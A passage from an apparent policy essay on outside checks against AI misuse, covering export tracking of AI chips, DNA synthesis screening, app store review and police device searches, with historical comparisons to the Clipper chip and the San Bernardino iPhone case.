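Congress is considering a simpler control, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere forbidden. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose between several methods, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman sensibly argues that inspectors should arrive without warning so that smugglers can't prepare. In mid-November, negotiators were still considering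 whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

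NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites Clipper as proof that built-in controls give attackers a way in. Clipper is weaker evidence for this than NVIDIA suggests, because the flaw Blaze found let users escape surveillance, and Monteiro notes that nobody found a flaw that exposed their data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, answers that Clipper was designed for reading private communications, whereas location software could not reveal what a chip was computing.

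That answer is convincing for location checks, but it also shows how little they would do about misuse. A chip in Texas would pass the test whether its user was designing a vaccine or attacking a hospital's computers. FlexHEG could detect more, and its rules could change after people had bought the chips. In that respect it resembles client-side scanning far more than data filtering does. Gomes accepts that governments might use it to shut down computing they dislike. To limit this, Gomes would require several parties to approve each restriction, public records of every action, and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

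### Suppliers of synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. Bengio and colleagues list this screening among the measures that can limit harm when a model's own safeguards fail. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from an altered model, a hosted one or a textbook.

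Screening has some of the weaknesses of a photo scanner. A redesigned sequence may no longer resemble anything on the list. A buyer can also split an order between companies, choose one that doesn't screen, or make short pieces on a laboratory machine. Each of these takes skill, which many would-be attackers hope to get from the model. Hacking has no equivalent to screening, because an attacker with a computer and an internet connection needs no special supplies.

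### App stores

Apple and Google review apps before offering them in their stores. They see the program, its description and the developer's account, and can remove an app that exists to make fake nude pictures of real people. They don't see the messages people send or their requests to a model, and they can't stop someone from using a website or installing a program from elsewhere, which is normal on a desktop computer and possible on most Android phones.

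App stores therefore mainly affect casual users, who are numerous and may never look elsewhere for apps. Governments also already know how to use the stores as chokepoints, as Apple's removal of a Russian opposition group's voting app showed. A law that required stores to reject every messaging app without a scanner would reach most phones without breaking any encryption, but the most determined offenders could still install something else.

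### Warrants to search devices

Police can also search the device itself, where messages are readable. After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, the FBI had one attacker's iPhone, and his employer, which owned the phone, had agreed to a search. But a security feature could erase the phone's data after too many wrong passcode guesses. The FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and install a version of the phone's software without that feature. Apple fought the order, and the dispute ended when the FBI got into the phone with outside help.

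A search of this kind can reveal far more than a scanner, including old conversations, contacts and photos. But the police need a suspect first, and the search usually comes after the crime. It can also fail if the phone stays locked, the messages have disappeared or the suspect lives in a country that won't cooperate. The effort limits how many people the police can search, and where the law requires a warrant, a judge has to agree that there is a good reason for the search.

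The journalist Steven Levy thought the 1990s disputes had ended in a bargain in which police could use warrants and their own codebreaking but could not demand weaker systems for everyone. Monteiro doubts the matter was ever settled. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 led experts to suspect that the NSA had secretly planted a weakness in a standard method for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on.

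Searches can help with AI misuse too. A seized computer may hold an altered model, the text used to retrain it and a finished exploit. If the suspect ran the model on that computer, it may also hold the only record of what they asked the model, provided the software kept one.
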